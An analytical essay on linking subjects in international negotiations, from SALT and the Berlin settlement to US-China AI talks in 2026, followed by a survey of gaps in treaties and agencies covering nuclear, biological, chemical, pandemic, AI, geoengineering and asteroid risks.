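Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, studied how adding or removing subjects and parties affects a negotiation. Such changes can create room for an agreement or destroy it, and sometimes they only help the stronger side. In the two-country example, B might also demand that A recognise B's claim to a disputed island. If that lowers A's payoff by 4, A would end up 2 worse off and would reject the whole package, including the parts it wanted.

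Taking one issue out of the negotiations made a nuclear arms agreement possible in 1987. At Reykjavik the year before, Mikhail Gorbachev had offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons, but only if Ronald Reagan accepted restrictions on his planned missile defence system. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without a deal. In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped that condition for an agreement on intermediate-range missiles, and in December the two leaders signed a treaty to eliminate them.

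Large packages are also harder to negotiate. Sebenius warned that they can become unexpectedly complex and require negotiators to have more information, and Carraro and Marchiori (2004) note in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* that the early work on linkage stressed these problems too. Every extra subject tends to bring in another ministry with its own objections. If everybody has to approve the whole text, one objection can block it. Russia alone blocked the final document of the 2022 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference over a Ukrainian nuclear power station, and members also quarrelled over Iran at the 2026 conference.

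The two countries then have to carry out what they signed. If B opens its bases first, A could keep its defences and use what its inspectors learned. The countries can limit this risk by moving in stages, with A dismantling a few interceptors after every few inspections.

### How one quarrel can stop everything

Linking negotiations also means that a quarrel in one field can disrupt cooperation in the others. Suppose two governments cooperate on nuclear weapons, disease, climate and AI, and each field has an independent 10% chance each year of a serious quarrel. If they keep the fields separate, cooperation survives the year in an average of 3.6 of the four. If a quarrel in one field stops cooperation in all of them, cooperation survives only when there are no quarrels. The chance of that is 0.9 to the power of four, or about 66%, so the average falls to 2.6 fields.

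A supporter of linkage can reply that governments will quarrel less if they have more to lose. The Montreal Protocol worked partly this way, because a country that refused to protect the ozone layer risked losing trade. In the example, linkage would break even if it cut the chance of a quarrel in each field from 10% to about 2.6%. A reduction that large seems possible for a minor dispute over fishing rights, but much less likely for a subject such as Taiwan, on which China's leaders would probably accept heavy losses before giving way.

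### Linkage in the SALT years

Richard Nixon took office in January 1969 wanting to use the Soviet Union's interest in arms talks as leverage. He said the talks should take place in a way and at a time that would also help with political problems such as the Middle East. He and his adviser Henry Kissinger particularly wanted Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War. They got very little help, and the SALT talks on long-range weapons still began in November.

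A narrower bargain over Berlin worked better. The Soviet Union wanted West Germany to ratify a treaty accepting Europe's post-war borders, and Western governments wanted secure access to West Berlin, which lay inside East Germany. West Germany would not ratify the treaty without a Berlin agreement, and the Soviet Union would not let the Berlin agreement take effect until West Germany ratified the treaty. Both the treaty and the agreement came into force on the same day in June 1972. This is close to the kind of exchange Tollison and Willett had in mind, since each side gave up something the other wanted more.

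The superpowers also succeeded by linking two kinds of weapon. Soviet negotiators wanted a separate agreement on missile defence, but the Americans insisted on limiting offensive missiles at the same time. In May 1971 the two governments agreed to work on both, and a year later they signed both agreements, known together as SALT I, in Moscow. The summit nearly didn't happen, because two weeks earlier Nixon had ordered the mining of North Vietnam's ports, which Soviet ships were using. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, received Nixon anyway, so SALT I succeeded partly because Brezhnev declined to link it to Vietnam.

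Later attempts at linkage went worse. In 1974 the US Congress made normal trade terms for the Soviet Union depend on freer emigration, mainly for Jews. Moscow rejected the trade agreement, and emigration, which had already begun to fall, fell further. Jimmy Carter signed the SALT II treaty in June 1979, but after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, he asked the Senate to put off its vote, which it never held. Limits on missiles were still as useful to the United States as before the invasion, and both countries largely kept to the treaty's limits until 1986 without ratifying it. But few senators wanted to approve an agreement with a government that had just invaded its neighbour, so Carter might have lost the vote whatever he thought about linkage.

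### China's suspensions of talks

In September 2021 the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, told the American climate envoy, John Kerry, that the United States wanted climate cooperation to be an "oasis" in its relationship with China. He warned that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later become desert too.

Eleven months later Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China responded by cancelling three sets of military talks and suspending cooperation on climate change and four other subjects, including drugs and illegal migration. Kerry objected that this would punish the whole world rather than the United States. Climate talks resumed after about three months, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Bali, but most high-level military contacts did not recover until November 2023. In the meantime the two countries' ships and aircraft kept meeting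 at close range. In June 2023 a Chinese destroyer cut across the path of an American one in the Taiwan Strait, about 150 yards away.

The United States also let one dispute interrupt other business. In February 2023, Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing because a Chinese surveillance balloon had crossed the country. After an American fighter shot the balloon down, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

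On 6 November 2023 Chinese and American officials held their countries' first talks on nuclear arms control in almost five years. There was no second round. In July 2024 China's foreign ministry said it had decided not to continue because the United States kept selling weapons to Taiwan. Yet the two militaries kept talking, and four months later Xi agreed with Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

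This suggests that China chose what to suspend. It already had little enthusiasm for nuclear talks because it thinks the countries with the largest arsenals should cut first. Taiwan may have been a sincere reason, an excuse or both. Either way, China suspended talks that the United States wanted more than China did, as a government would if it were using the suspension as leverage.

The military channels are working again. Crisis communication officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, and the two militaries discussed dangerous encounters at sea and in the air in Shanghai later that month, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The Shanghai meeting is part of a series that China cancelled in 2022. A planned memorandum on preventing accidents is moving slowly, partly because American officials disagree about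 it. At the Shenzhen summit, Xi also praised joint work on drugs and illegal migration, two more of the subjects from 2022, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

### Smallpox

Smallpox killed at least 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1958, soon after ending its years-long boycott of the World Health Organization, the Soviet Union proposed that all countries work together to eradicate the disease. It later donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. The United States provided money and specialists, and an American doctor, Donald Henderson, ran the intensified campaign that began in 1967.

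The work to eradicate smallpox continued through the Vietnam War and the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia. The last natural case appeared in Somalia in October 1977, while Somalia was fighting Ethiopia over the Ogaden region. Soviet and Cuban support for Ethiopia seriously damaged relations with Washington. Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, later said that SALT "lies buried in the sands of the Ogaden". The vaccinators kept working, and in 1980 the World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated.

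Smallpox was an easier subject than most. Neither superpower gained anything from an outbreak, and vaccination didn't require anyone to reveal military secrets. Doctors could also easily tell whether they were succeeding. Governments that want to limit missiles or AI have none of these advantages.

Cooperation on smallpox eradication did not make the Soviet Union more trustworthy on biological weapons. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of its secret weapons programme, the country later produced smallpox virus by the ton. The eradication campaign's success made the weapon more dangerous, because countries stopped vaccinating their populations. Keeping health separate from the rivalry allowed the doctors to do their work, but it did not restrain the weapons programme. The campaign was still clearly worthwhile. If the two governments had made it depend on a biological weapons ban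 with inspections, both the campaign and the ban would probably have taken a very long time to achieve.

### The American and Chinese talks on AI

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI. American diplomats and White House officials met a Chinese team led by the foreign ministry in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on technology. They issued no joint statement and did not hold another round of talks.

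The subject became more urgent in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found software security flaws that human experts had missed for decades. Before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued that official talks were worthwhile despite justified scepticism, because Chinese models would probably soon have similar abilities. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was already working with the 11 largest American banks to fix their weaknesses.

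Bessent doubted there would be any talks if China were ahead in AI. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* also quotes him saying that the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into its approach and then take it to the rest of the world. Chinese officials could easily hear this as an attempt to use a technical lead to control the rules, the kind of linkage that Tollison and Willett contrasted with mutual gain.

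Neither government's official account of the May summit explicitly mentioned technology, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. But Beijing soon confirmed a formal dialogue on AI. SCMP's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) gives a shared worry about terrorists and criminal gangs as one motive.

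The first session took place in September during the countries' eighth round of trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described it as part of the trade consultation mechanism. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who already led the trade negotiations, also led this session.

Trump and Xi approved the arrangement in Washington a few days later. They agreed to continue the dialogue, with another meeting by November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a short Chinese bulletin, contains the same commitments but keeps the term "artificial intelligence", whereas the White House said both sides would call it "super intelligence". Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using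 the channel or what each side would tell the other.

The White House announced the AI channel along with positions on several unrelated subjects, including opposition to tolls on international waterways and agreement that Iran can never have a nuclear weapon (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The year's first two summits also produced a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Announcing agreements together doesn't make one depend on another, and neither government has said that the AI channel will close if the truce ends. But the same two officials manage both the channel and the truce, so a breakdown over tariffs could easily interrupt the talks on AI.

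Bessent set out his aims on 10 November in a speech in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. Two Chinese ministries objected, but Xi met Trump on 19 November and called for closer communication to guard against AI's dangers and keep it under human control.

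The day after that meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed, more specifically, that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would go beyond Xi's 2024 agreement with Biden, which concerned only nuclear weapons. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Xi's published remarks concern human control of AI in general, so it is unclear whether China thinks it has made a promise about military operations.

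The officials were due to hold their next AI dialogue on 27 November, according to Taiwan's United Daily News. By early December, neither government appeared to have confirmed that the meeting took place or announced a result. The only known result of the November exchanges is therefore a spoken American account of an agreement, with no published details of how the incident channel would work.

### Which subjects to tie together

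Linking all the negotiations gives each side the most to trade. The Berlin settlement shows that a bargain across different subjects can work, but it involved two specific exchanges that each side could watch the other carry out. Threatening to stop cooperation in one field to punish behaviour in another has a worse record. China's 2022 suspensions did not change American policy on Taiwan, and the 1974 trade law did not quickly free Soviet emigrants. Cooperation on a worldwide danger is also poor leverage, because stopping it hurts the government that stops and many countries outside the dispute.

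Linking security subjects makes more sense when a measure on one changes the value of a measure on another. Limits on missile defence make limits on missiles easier to accept, so it made sense to negotiate the 1972 agreements on the two together. A future deal with China might also need to cover both. Reykjavik shows that even a sensible link can block an agreement if a leader cares deeply about one of the linked subjects.

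Trading chips for AI safety looks attractive for similar reasons. China wants better access to advanced chips, and the United States wants Chinese developers to test dangerous models carefully. But the chips would help those developers train more powerful models, which would add to the danger that the testing was supposed to reduce. China may also value access to the chips less than Americans assume, since it ordered few of the H200 chips that it could buy under licence in 2026.

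The third choice is to protect technical channels from political disputes. Besides smallpox, some evidence for this comes from the American and Soviet navies. At the 1972 Moscow summit, their governments signed an agreement on avoiding incidents at sea. Officers kept meeting under it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when SALT II had stalled. The agreement began as part of a wider improvement in relations but did not depend on it afterwards.

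In 2022, China cancelled talks with the United States that were very similar to those between the American and Soviet navies during the Cold War. The Cold War talks may have lasted because both navies feared collisions about equally, whereas China sees American patrols near its coast as the problem. Some Chinese analysts compare safety rules for these patrols to giving a seat belt to a speeding driver. A government that thinks talks mainly help the other side will be tempted to end them, whatever the agreement says.

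These cases are few, nearly all are between two powers, and none involves a combined deal among three nuclear rivals. Quiet bargains also leave less of a public record than suspensions do, so linking negotiations may have worked more often than it appears. The evidence still supports keeping emergency channels separate from other disputes, because a government gains little from not knowing whether an attack on its computers was an accident.

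For the AI channel, this would mean separating the people who answer urgent messages from the trade negotiations before the truce expires in January. Moving the whole dialogue might be a mistake, because Bessent and He can reach their leaders and no other office has a clear claim to the job. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies with some relevant expertise or authority, none of which is clearly responsible for testing models or negotiating risk reduction, and describes a parallel problem in China. The two officials could keep the political talks and hand the incident channel to a permanent technical staff on each side, with instructions to answer during any dispute. The two staffs should also send each other regular test messages, as operators on the line between Washington and Moscow did every hour during the Cold War.

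## Which threats do existing treaties and agencies cover?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has inspectors. No international agency is responsible for passing on warnings about AI incidents, so the United States and China had to set up their own channel. A government that fears a neighbour is about to start geoengineering to cool the Earth also has no obvious body to complain to.

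Rhodes and Kemp mapped these differences in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (2024), using research from 2019. For each of eight hazards, they identified the treaties, UN agencies, scientific networks and voluntary company rules, then judged what these covered and missed. They did the same for inequality and ecological collapse, which could make a catastrophe more likely or harder to survive.

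They found the most agreements on nuclear war, on climate change, and on disease, which they grouped with biological and chemical weapons. They found very little on AI, solar geoengineering, asteroids and huge volcanic eruptions.

A threat can be badly managed even when many agreements cover it. A database that Rhodes and Kemp cite lists about 1,300 multilateral environmental agreements and 2,200 bilateral ones, yet one index of the world's wildlife fell by more than half between 1970 and the late 2010s. Climate treaties cover emissions, adaptation and finance, but none sets out what governments should do if a major ice sheet starts to collapse.

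Governments also don't give the most attention to the most likely threats. Rhodes and Kemp cite an estimate of one super-eruption about every 17,000 years, whereas globally catastrophic asteroids hit once in several hundred thousand years. Yet a UN committee and two international expert groups deal with asteroids, while volcanoes have mainly a network of scientists, and countries use different volcanic alert levels. This may be because people can deflect an asteroid but can't stop an eruption, though warnings and food stores would help with either.

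Rhodes and Kemp made these judgements before Covid-19, and some of the coverage has since changed. The table covers seven threats. The staff and budget figures for the two weapons conventions come from Rhodes and Kemp and date from 2019.

| Threat | Main agreement | Members | Verification | Enforcement | Secretariat | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Non-Proliferation Treaty (1970) | 191 | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material in members without the bomb | IAEA's board can report a country to the UN Security Council | IAEA has about 2,500 staff; the treaty has none of its own | No deadline for the five nuclear-armed members to disarm |
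| Biological weapons | Biological Weapons Convention (1975) | Nearly 190 | None | Complaint to the Security Council | Three staff | No inspectors |
| Chemical weapons | Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) | 193 | Declarations and regular inspections | Loss of voting rights; referral to the UN | About 500 staff, €70 million a year | A member can hide weapons, as Syria did |
| Pandemics | International Health Regulations (2005) | 196 before the US left the World Health Organization (WHO) | Countries report on themselves | None | WHO has about $4.2 billion for 2026–27 | No settled way to share viruses and vaccines |
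| Advanced AI | No treaty on catastrophic risks; a UN panel and dialogue | Open to all UN members | None | None | No dedicated agency | No binding worldwide rules for the most capable systems |
| Solar geoengineering | No treaty; a 2010 decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity | 196, without the US | None | None | No dedicated agency | Nothing to stop one country from starting |
| Asteroid impact | No treaty; a UN space committee and two expert groups | 92 on the committee in 2019 | Astronomers check each other's data | None | A small UN office | Nobody has authority to order a deflection |

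The UN counts 191 parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including North Korea, which announced in 2003 that it was leaving. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

### Why chemical weapons have inspectors and biological weapons don't

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention ban making any poison or germ for hostile use, whether or not it appears on a list, so a new toxin is illegal as a weapon from the day somebody invents it. However, only the chemical convention has inspectors to check that countries obey. The biological convention has a support unit, which has grown from three people to four.

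The difference is partly technical. An army that wants to use nerve gas needs tons of it. A bacterium that divides every half hour can become a trillion bacteria in 20 hours, so a country could keep a small sample and grow a weapon when it wanted one. Vaccine makers use much of the same equipment. Inspectors might find nothing suspicious at a site that had produced weapons a month earlier.

Politics also mattered. Governments spent six years negotiating an inspection system for biological weapons, but in July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. It argued that inspections would miss cheats and expose the secrets of American drug companies and defence laboratories.

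Without inspectors, accusations are hard to settle. In 2022 Russia claimed that the United States was supporting biological weapons work in Ukraine, and asked the Security Council to investigate. Only China voted with Russia. Nobody had produced convincing evidence for the claim, but there was no permanent team to examine the laboratories. The UN secretary-general can send experts to investigate an alleged attack, but not a suspected stockpile.

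In December 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention created a working group to find ways to strengthen it, including verification. The group had still not reached agreement after its sixth session in August 2025. The next month Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. AI could perhaps search trade records and scientific papers for suspicious patterns, but people would still have to visit laboratories. The next review conference is due by the end of 2027, and a single member's objection could block its decisions.

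The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better record. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. But Syria kept some weapons back when it joined in 2013, and in 2017 its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun, killing more than 80 people.

The other members could respond because the Chemical Weapons Convention allows decisions by a two-thirds vote when members can't all agree. In 2018 they gave the convention's inspectorate the power to name those responsible for attacks, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15. Russia opposed both decisions. The suspension was a mild penalty for killing people with nerve gas, but Russia alone could have blocked it if the convention had required consensus.

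Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention also voted to narrow a gap that Rhodes and Kemp describe. The convention lets police use some toxic chemicals, and governments disagreed about which. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. In 2021 the members decided that spraying such drugs does not count as law enforcement.

### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

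WHO's International Health Regulations require a government to report a potential international health emergency within 24 hours of assessing it. They also require countries to maintain basic abilities such as laboratory testing. WHO cannot enter a country uninvited or punish one that fails to report.

The 2019 Global Health Security Index, which Rhodes and Kemp cite, found that no country was fully prepared for a pandemic. It ranked the United States first, but the United States went on to record more Covid-19 deaths than any other country. Countries were indeed unprepared, but the rankings were a poor guide to which would cope best.

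Governments adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. It doesn't bind any country yet, although WHO describes it as legally binding. WHO's members postponed the hardest part, an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them. According to Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system* (2026), countries cannot begin to consider ratifying the agreement until they have adopted the annex. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it comes into force.

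The annex is meant to be an exchange. A country that found a dangerous new virus would quickly share samples and the genetic sequence. In return, it would get fair access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies made with them. Poorer countries insist on this partly because of a dispute around the start of 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO. Indonesia objected that foreign companies could use the samples to make vaccines that Indonesians couldn't afford. WHO later arranged a similar exchange, but only for influenza.

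During a pandemic emergency, participating companies would give WHO access to about 20% of their production, at least half of it donated, according to Rebel News' *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), an article hostile to the agreement. If those companies made 10 billion doses in a year, WHO would have access to 2 billion, enough for two doses each for about an eighth of humanity.

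Negotiators still disagree about who controls the samples and data. The African Group wants countries or regions to keep control of them, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*. A manufacturer would need one contract with a country or regional hub for access, and another with WHO for sharing benefits. Companies could sign these contracts in advance, but any that hadn't might lose weeks. On the other hand, poorer countries have little to bargain with once their samples are abroad.

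Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that in September governments were also still discussing which germs the system should cover and which laboratories and sequence databases should take part. The databases matter because a company may need only the genetic sequence to design a vaccine. If the company can download the sequence anonymously, WHO may be unable to show that the company owes anything in return.

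The ninth round of talks on the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex ended on 13 November with progress but no finished text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that three more rounds will follow between January and March. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the new target as May 2027, a year after the original deadline. The United States, home to many of the largest vaccine makers, left WHO in January 2026. American companies might still sign contracts with WHO, but their government has not promised to help.

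### How one dispute can stop a conference

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's members meet about every five years to review how it is working. By custom, they try to adopt a final document that no member opposes. On 22 May 2026, after four weeks of talks among 130 states in New York, they failed to adopt one for the third time in a row.

The main obstacle was the final draft's statement that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Taken literally, this repeats a duty that Iran accepted when it joined the treaty. But the United States and Israel had attacked Iranian nuclear facilities that were under IAEA safeguards, and an earlier draft had condemned the attacks. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball (2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*) that the United States insisted on keeping the statement. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of the condemnation.

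The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not ask the members to adopt the document because he could see that they did not agree. The American representative accused Iran of holding the members hostage. The Iranian representative accused the countries that had attacked Iran of misusing the conference. The United States told the meeting that it would have accepted the final draft, so Iran's refusal was enough to block it. But the United States could also have agreed to drop the sentence. Viet said other sections had caused difficulties too, so the members might not have adopted the document even without it.

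He had already cut the text from 13 pages to eight to avoid objections. He removed a paragraph on North Korea's weapons and another on Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station, apparently because of Russia. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the final version also dropped or weakened passages on no first use, a successor to New START and a halt to producing material for bombs. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-armed members worked together to remove specific commitments. A consensus document would therefore have committed them to very little.

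Large meetings make this problem worse. Suppose each of 130 states has an independent 1% chance of raising an objection that it won't give up. The chance that no state objects is 0.99^130, or about 27%. A two-thirds rule would almost always produce a decision in the same situation.

Efforts to regulate autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a person's decision, have run into the same difficulty. The 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons discussed these weapons in Geneva in November 2026, and seven countries proposed starting negotiations on rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other arms producers weakened the result. Members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding.

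A majority can vote for rules that the most important countries ignore, as the nuclear-armed states have ignored the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention could use votes effectively because they had accepted both the ban and the voting rule when they joined.

### Can a conference succeed without a document?

Just before the New York conference, Hartwell and Spilman argued in *The False Binary* (2026) that people were wrong to judge it only by whether it produced a consensus document. (The British government funded their project, but the opinions are their own.) Members had produced one at four of the ten earlier conferences, in 1975, 1985, 2000 and 2010. In 1995 they could not agree on a review of the treaty, but they made the treaty permanent, which was probably more important than anything in the four documents. The 1990 conference produced no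 consensus document, but proposals made there later influenced the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider powers to look for undeclared nuclear activity.

A consensus document can also achieve little. In 2000 the members agreed on 13 steps towards disarmament, including preserving and strengthening the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but the United States announced the next year that it would leave that treaty.

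Hartwell and Spilman suggested several alternatives, such as adopting separate decisions on the subjects where everybody agreed. In 2010 members had kept an agreed action plan separate from a review that recorded their disagreements. Hartwell and Spilman warned that a package of this kind needs early planning and wide support. The United States later tried something similar in New York without either, proposing in the last hours of the closing session to save seven paragraphs on improving future reviews. Japan supported the idea, but Russia and China opposed it, and it failed.

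Losing the draft mattered because it would have had the nuclear-armed members discuss their progress reports face to face with the others at the next conference, in 2031. Viet called a third failure "disastrous". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, pointed out that the treaty's legal duties remain in force, but she wanted members to take the failures very seriously.

Hartwell and Spilman are right that the missing document is a poor measure of how well the treaty is working, since IAEA inspectors can do their work without it. Iran's failure to cooperate fully with the inspectors is a more direct danger, because other governments have to guess what Iran is doing. But countries without nuclear weapons agreed to forgo them partly in return for a promise of disarmament, and each failed conference gives them another reason to doubt that promise.

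### New UN panels on AI and nuclear war

When Rhodes and Kemp made their map, no international law governed the development of AI with human-level abilities across many tasks. That gap remains, but in August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies to discuss AI. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) lists them among the recent steps towards a worldwide system.

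The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who summarise research for governments once a year. The UN General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies and others. The resolution that created it scheduled meetings in Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can set rules or inspect a company, and neither deals with military AI.

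A scientific panel can be useful if governments disagree partly because they trust different experts. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has given governments a shared account of the science since 1990. However, its reports take years, and even an annual summary of AI research could be out of date within months. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also note that countries differ in their priorities and in their ability to govern AI, which a scientific report won't change.

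The UN's other new panel will study the effects of nuclear war. In a General Assembly committee vote in November 2024, 144 states supported the idea and only France, Russia and the United Kingdom opposed it. The panel's 21 scientists are due to report in 2027, almost four decades after the last UN study of this kind. They may narrow the dispute over how much soot a nuclear war would send into the stratosphere. Governments that already think a nuclear war would be disastrous may not change their arsenals in response to the report, but countries far from any likely target would learn more about their own danger.

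### Solar geoengineering and asteroids

No treaty deals specifically with solar geoengineering. In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity decided that no large geoengineering projects that might affect wildlife should go ahead until there was enough science to justify them. Rhodes and Kemp say some might see this as a moratorium in practice, but it isn't binding. The United States, one of the countries most able to begin geoengineering, never joined the convention. The 1976 treaty on weather weapons covers only hostile uses, and its preamble is favorable toward peaceful ones.

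International rules on geoengineering have changed little since 2019. Switzerland asked the UN Environment Assembly to examine the subject in 2019 and again in 2024, but governments could not agree on either proposal. In 2022 an American start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide from Mexico without asking permission. The amounts were far too small to cool the planet. Mexico then said it would ban such experiments, but its ban would not apply to launches in other countries.

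No treaty of this kind covers asteroids either, but cooperation works much better. Astronomers around the world share observations through the International Asteroid Warning Network, while space agencies plan possible responses in a separate group. In January 2025 the network warned governments about 2024 YR4, an asteroid roughly 60 metres across. The estimated chance that it would hit Earth in 2032 rose to about 3% in February, then fell almost to zero as astronomers made more observations.

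Governments find it easy to cooperate on detecting asteroids because nobody gives up an advantage by reporting one. But NASA pays for much of the search, and Rhodes and Kemp worry about what would happen if a major partner withdrew. Deflection would be harder to agree on than observation, since a push that was too weak could move the point of impact from one country to another.

### Threats that fall between agencies

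Suppose somebody uses an AI model to redesign a toxin, orders the DNA from a company abroad and makes the toxin in a rented laboratory. The Biological Weapons Convention bans such weapons but has no inspectors. Resolution 1540 requires governments to have laws against making them, but has no provisions on AI models. WHO publishes advice on laboratory safety and would help once people fell ill. The UN's AI panel could describe the danger in a report. No international body can make the developer test the model before release or make the DNA company screen the order.

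The biological convention also has little capacity to keep up with new science. The chemical weapons organisation has a scientific advisory board, whereas the biological convention relies heavily on universities and science academies for such advice. Even a board of biologists would need help from AI companies, because only the companies can study their unreleased models.

AI in nuclear command is another gap. Global Governance Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* warns that AI-enabled hacking could combine with old nuclear command systems to start a war by mistake. The first draft at the New York conference mentioned human control over nuclear weapons, but negotiators removed the reference. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons take place under a convention on conventional arms, and the UN's two AI bodies do not cover military uses. The General Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear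 command is not binding.

There is also no agency clearly responsible for planning for food shortages after a nuclear war, an asteroid impact or a huge eruption. Nuclear weapons treaties focus on preventing war, and the asteroid groups focus on finding and deflecting asteroids. The UN's disaster office works mainly on smaller natural disasters. Rhodes and Kemp found no central body with the power to foresee global catastrophes or coordinate the response.

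The recommendations in *An Anthology of Global Risk* include "tail risk treaties", under which governments would agree in advance to act much faster if an early warning sign appeared. For example, they might promise to double their emission cuts if an ice sheet began to collapse. They would first have to agree on what counts as a warning, which is difficult when scientists don't know exactly where the threshold lies.

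The same idea could apply to food. Governments could promise to keep grain exports open if smoke or ash cut sunlight by a certain amount. They would find this easier to agree on before anybody knew which countries would go hungry. But they might break the promise. When rice prices rose in 2007 and 2008, India and Vietnam restricted exports to protect their own people, even though the shortage was far smaller than the one a nuclear winter would cause.

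## Which international bodies can act across threats?

To honour a promise to keep grain exports open after a nuclear war or a huge volcanic eruption, somebody would have to know in advance which countries depend on imported grain, warn governments when smoke or ash began to dim the sun, decide that the promise now applied, and get ships to the right ports. Most catastrophes that span several agencies' responsibilities call for the same four tasks: assessing risks together, warning, deciding and coordinating a response.

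The United Nations has somebody who can attempt each task for almost any threat, but all of them have serious limits.

| Task | Who can do it across threats today | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing | The secretary-general, through the Global Risk Report | It is a survey of opinions |
| Warning | The secretary-general, who can bring a threat to peace before the Security Council | He relies on specialised agencies, and some threats have none |
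| Deciding | The Security Council | Any of five countries can veto a decision |
| Coordinating a response | The secretary-general and the UN's emergency relief coordinator | They cannot give orders to governments, companies or independent agencies |

### A survey of 28 risks

The first Global Risk Report, by the United Nations (2024), drew on an online survey run from February to May 2024. The organisers received 1,786 responses and kept 1,111, discarding mostly unfinished ones. The respondents came from 136 countries and included government officials, risk experts, business people and campaigners. They rated how likely each of 28 risks was to harm a large part of humanity by 2050 and how severe the harm would be, both on a scale from 1 to 7. Inaction on climate change ranked as the most important risk.

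Each person also rated international institutions on five of the risks, chosen at random. They judged how well the institutions could spot a risk, make it less likely and limit the damage. The average scores were 4.7 for spotting risks and 4.1 for each of the other two.

| Risk | Preparedness score, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Inaction on climate change | 4.8 |
| Large-scale war | 4.3 |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 4.2 |
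| New pandemic | 4.2 |
| AI and other new technologies | 4.1 |
| Geoengineering disasters | 4.1 |
| Breakdown of cybersecurity | 3.9 |
| Events in space, such as solar storms and asteroid impacts | 3.6 |

UN Secretary-General António Guterres wrote in the preface that the world was "dangerously unprepared" for the risks that matter most. He may be right, but the scores provide little evidence of it. The average for all 28 risks was 4.3, slightly above the middle of the scale, and the best and worst scores differed by only 1.2 points.

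The small differences in the table don't mean much either. Each of the 1,111 people rated five risks, so about 200 people rated any one risk. If their answers typically differed from the average by 1.5 points, chance could easily move a score by 0.2, which is more than the gap between AI and pandemics.

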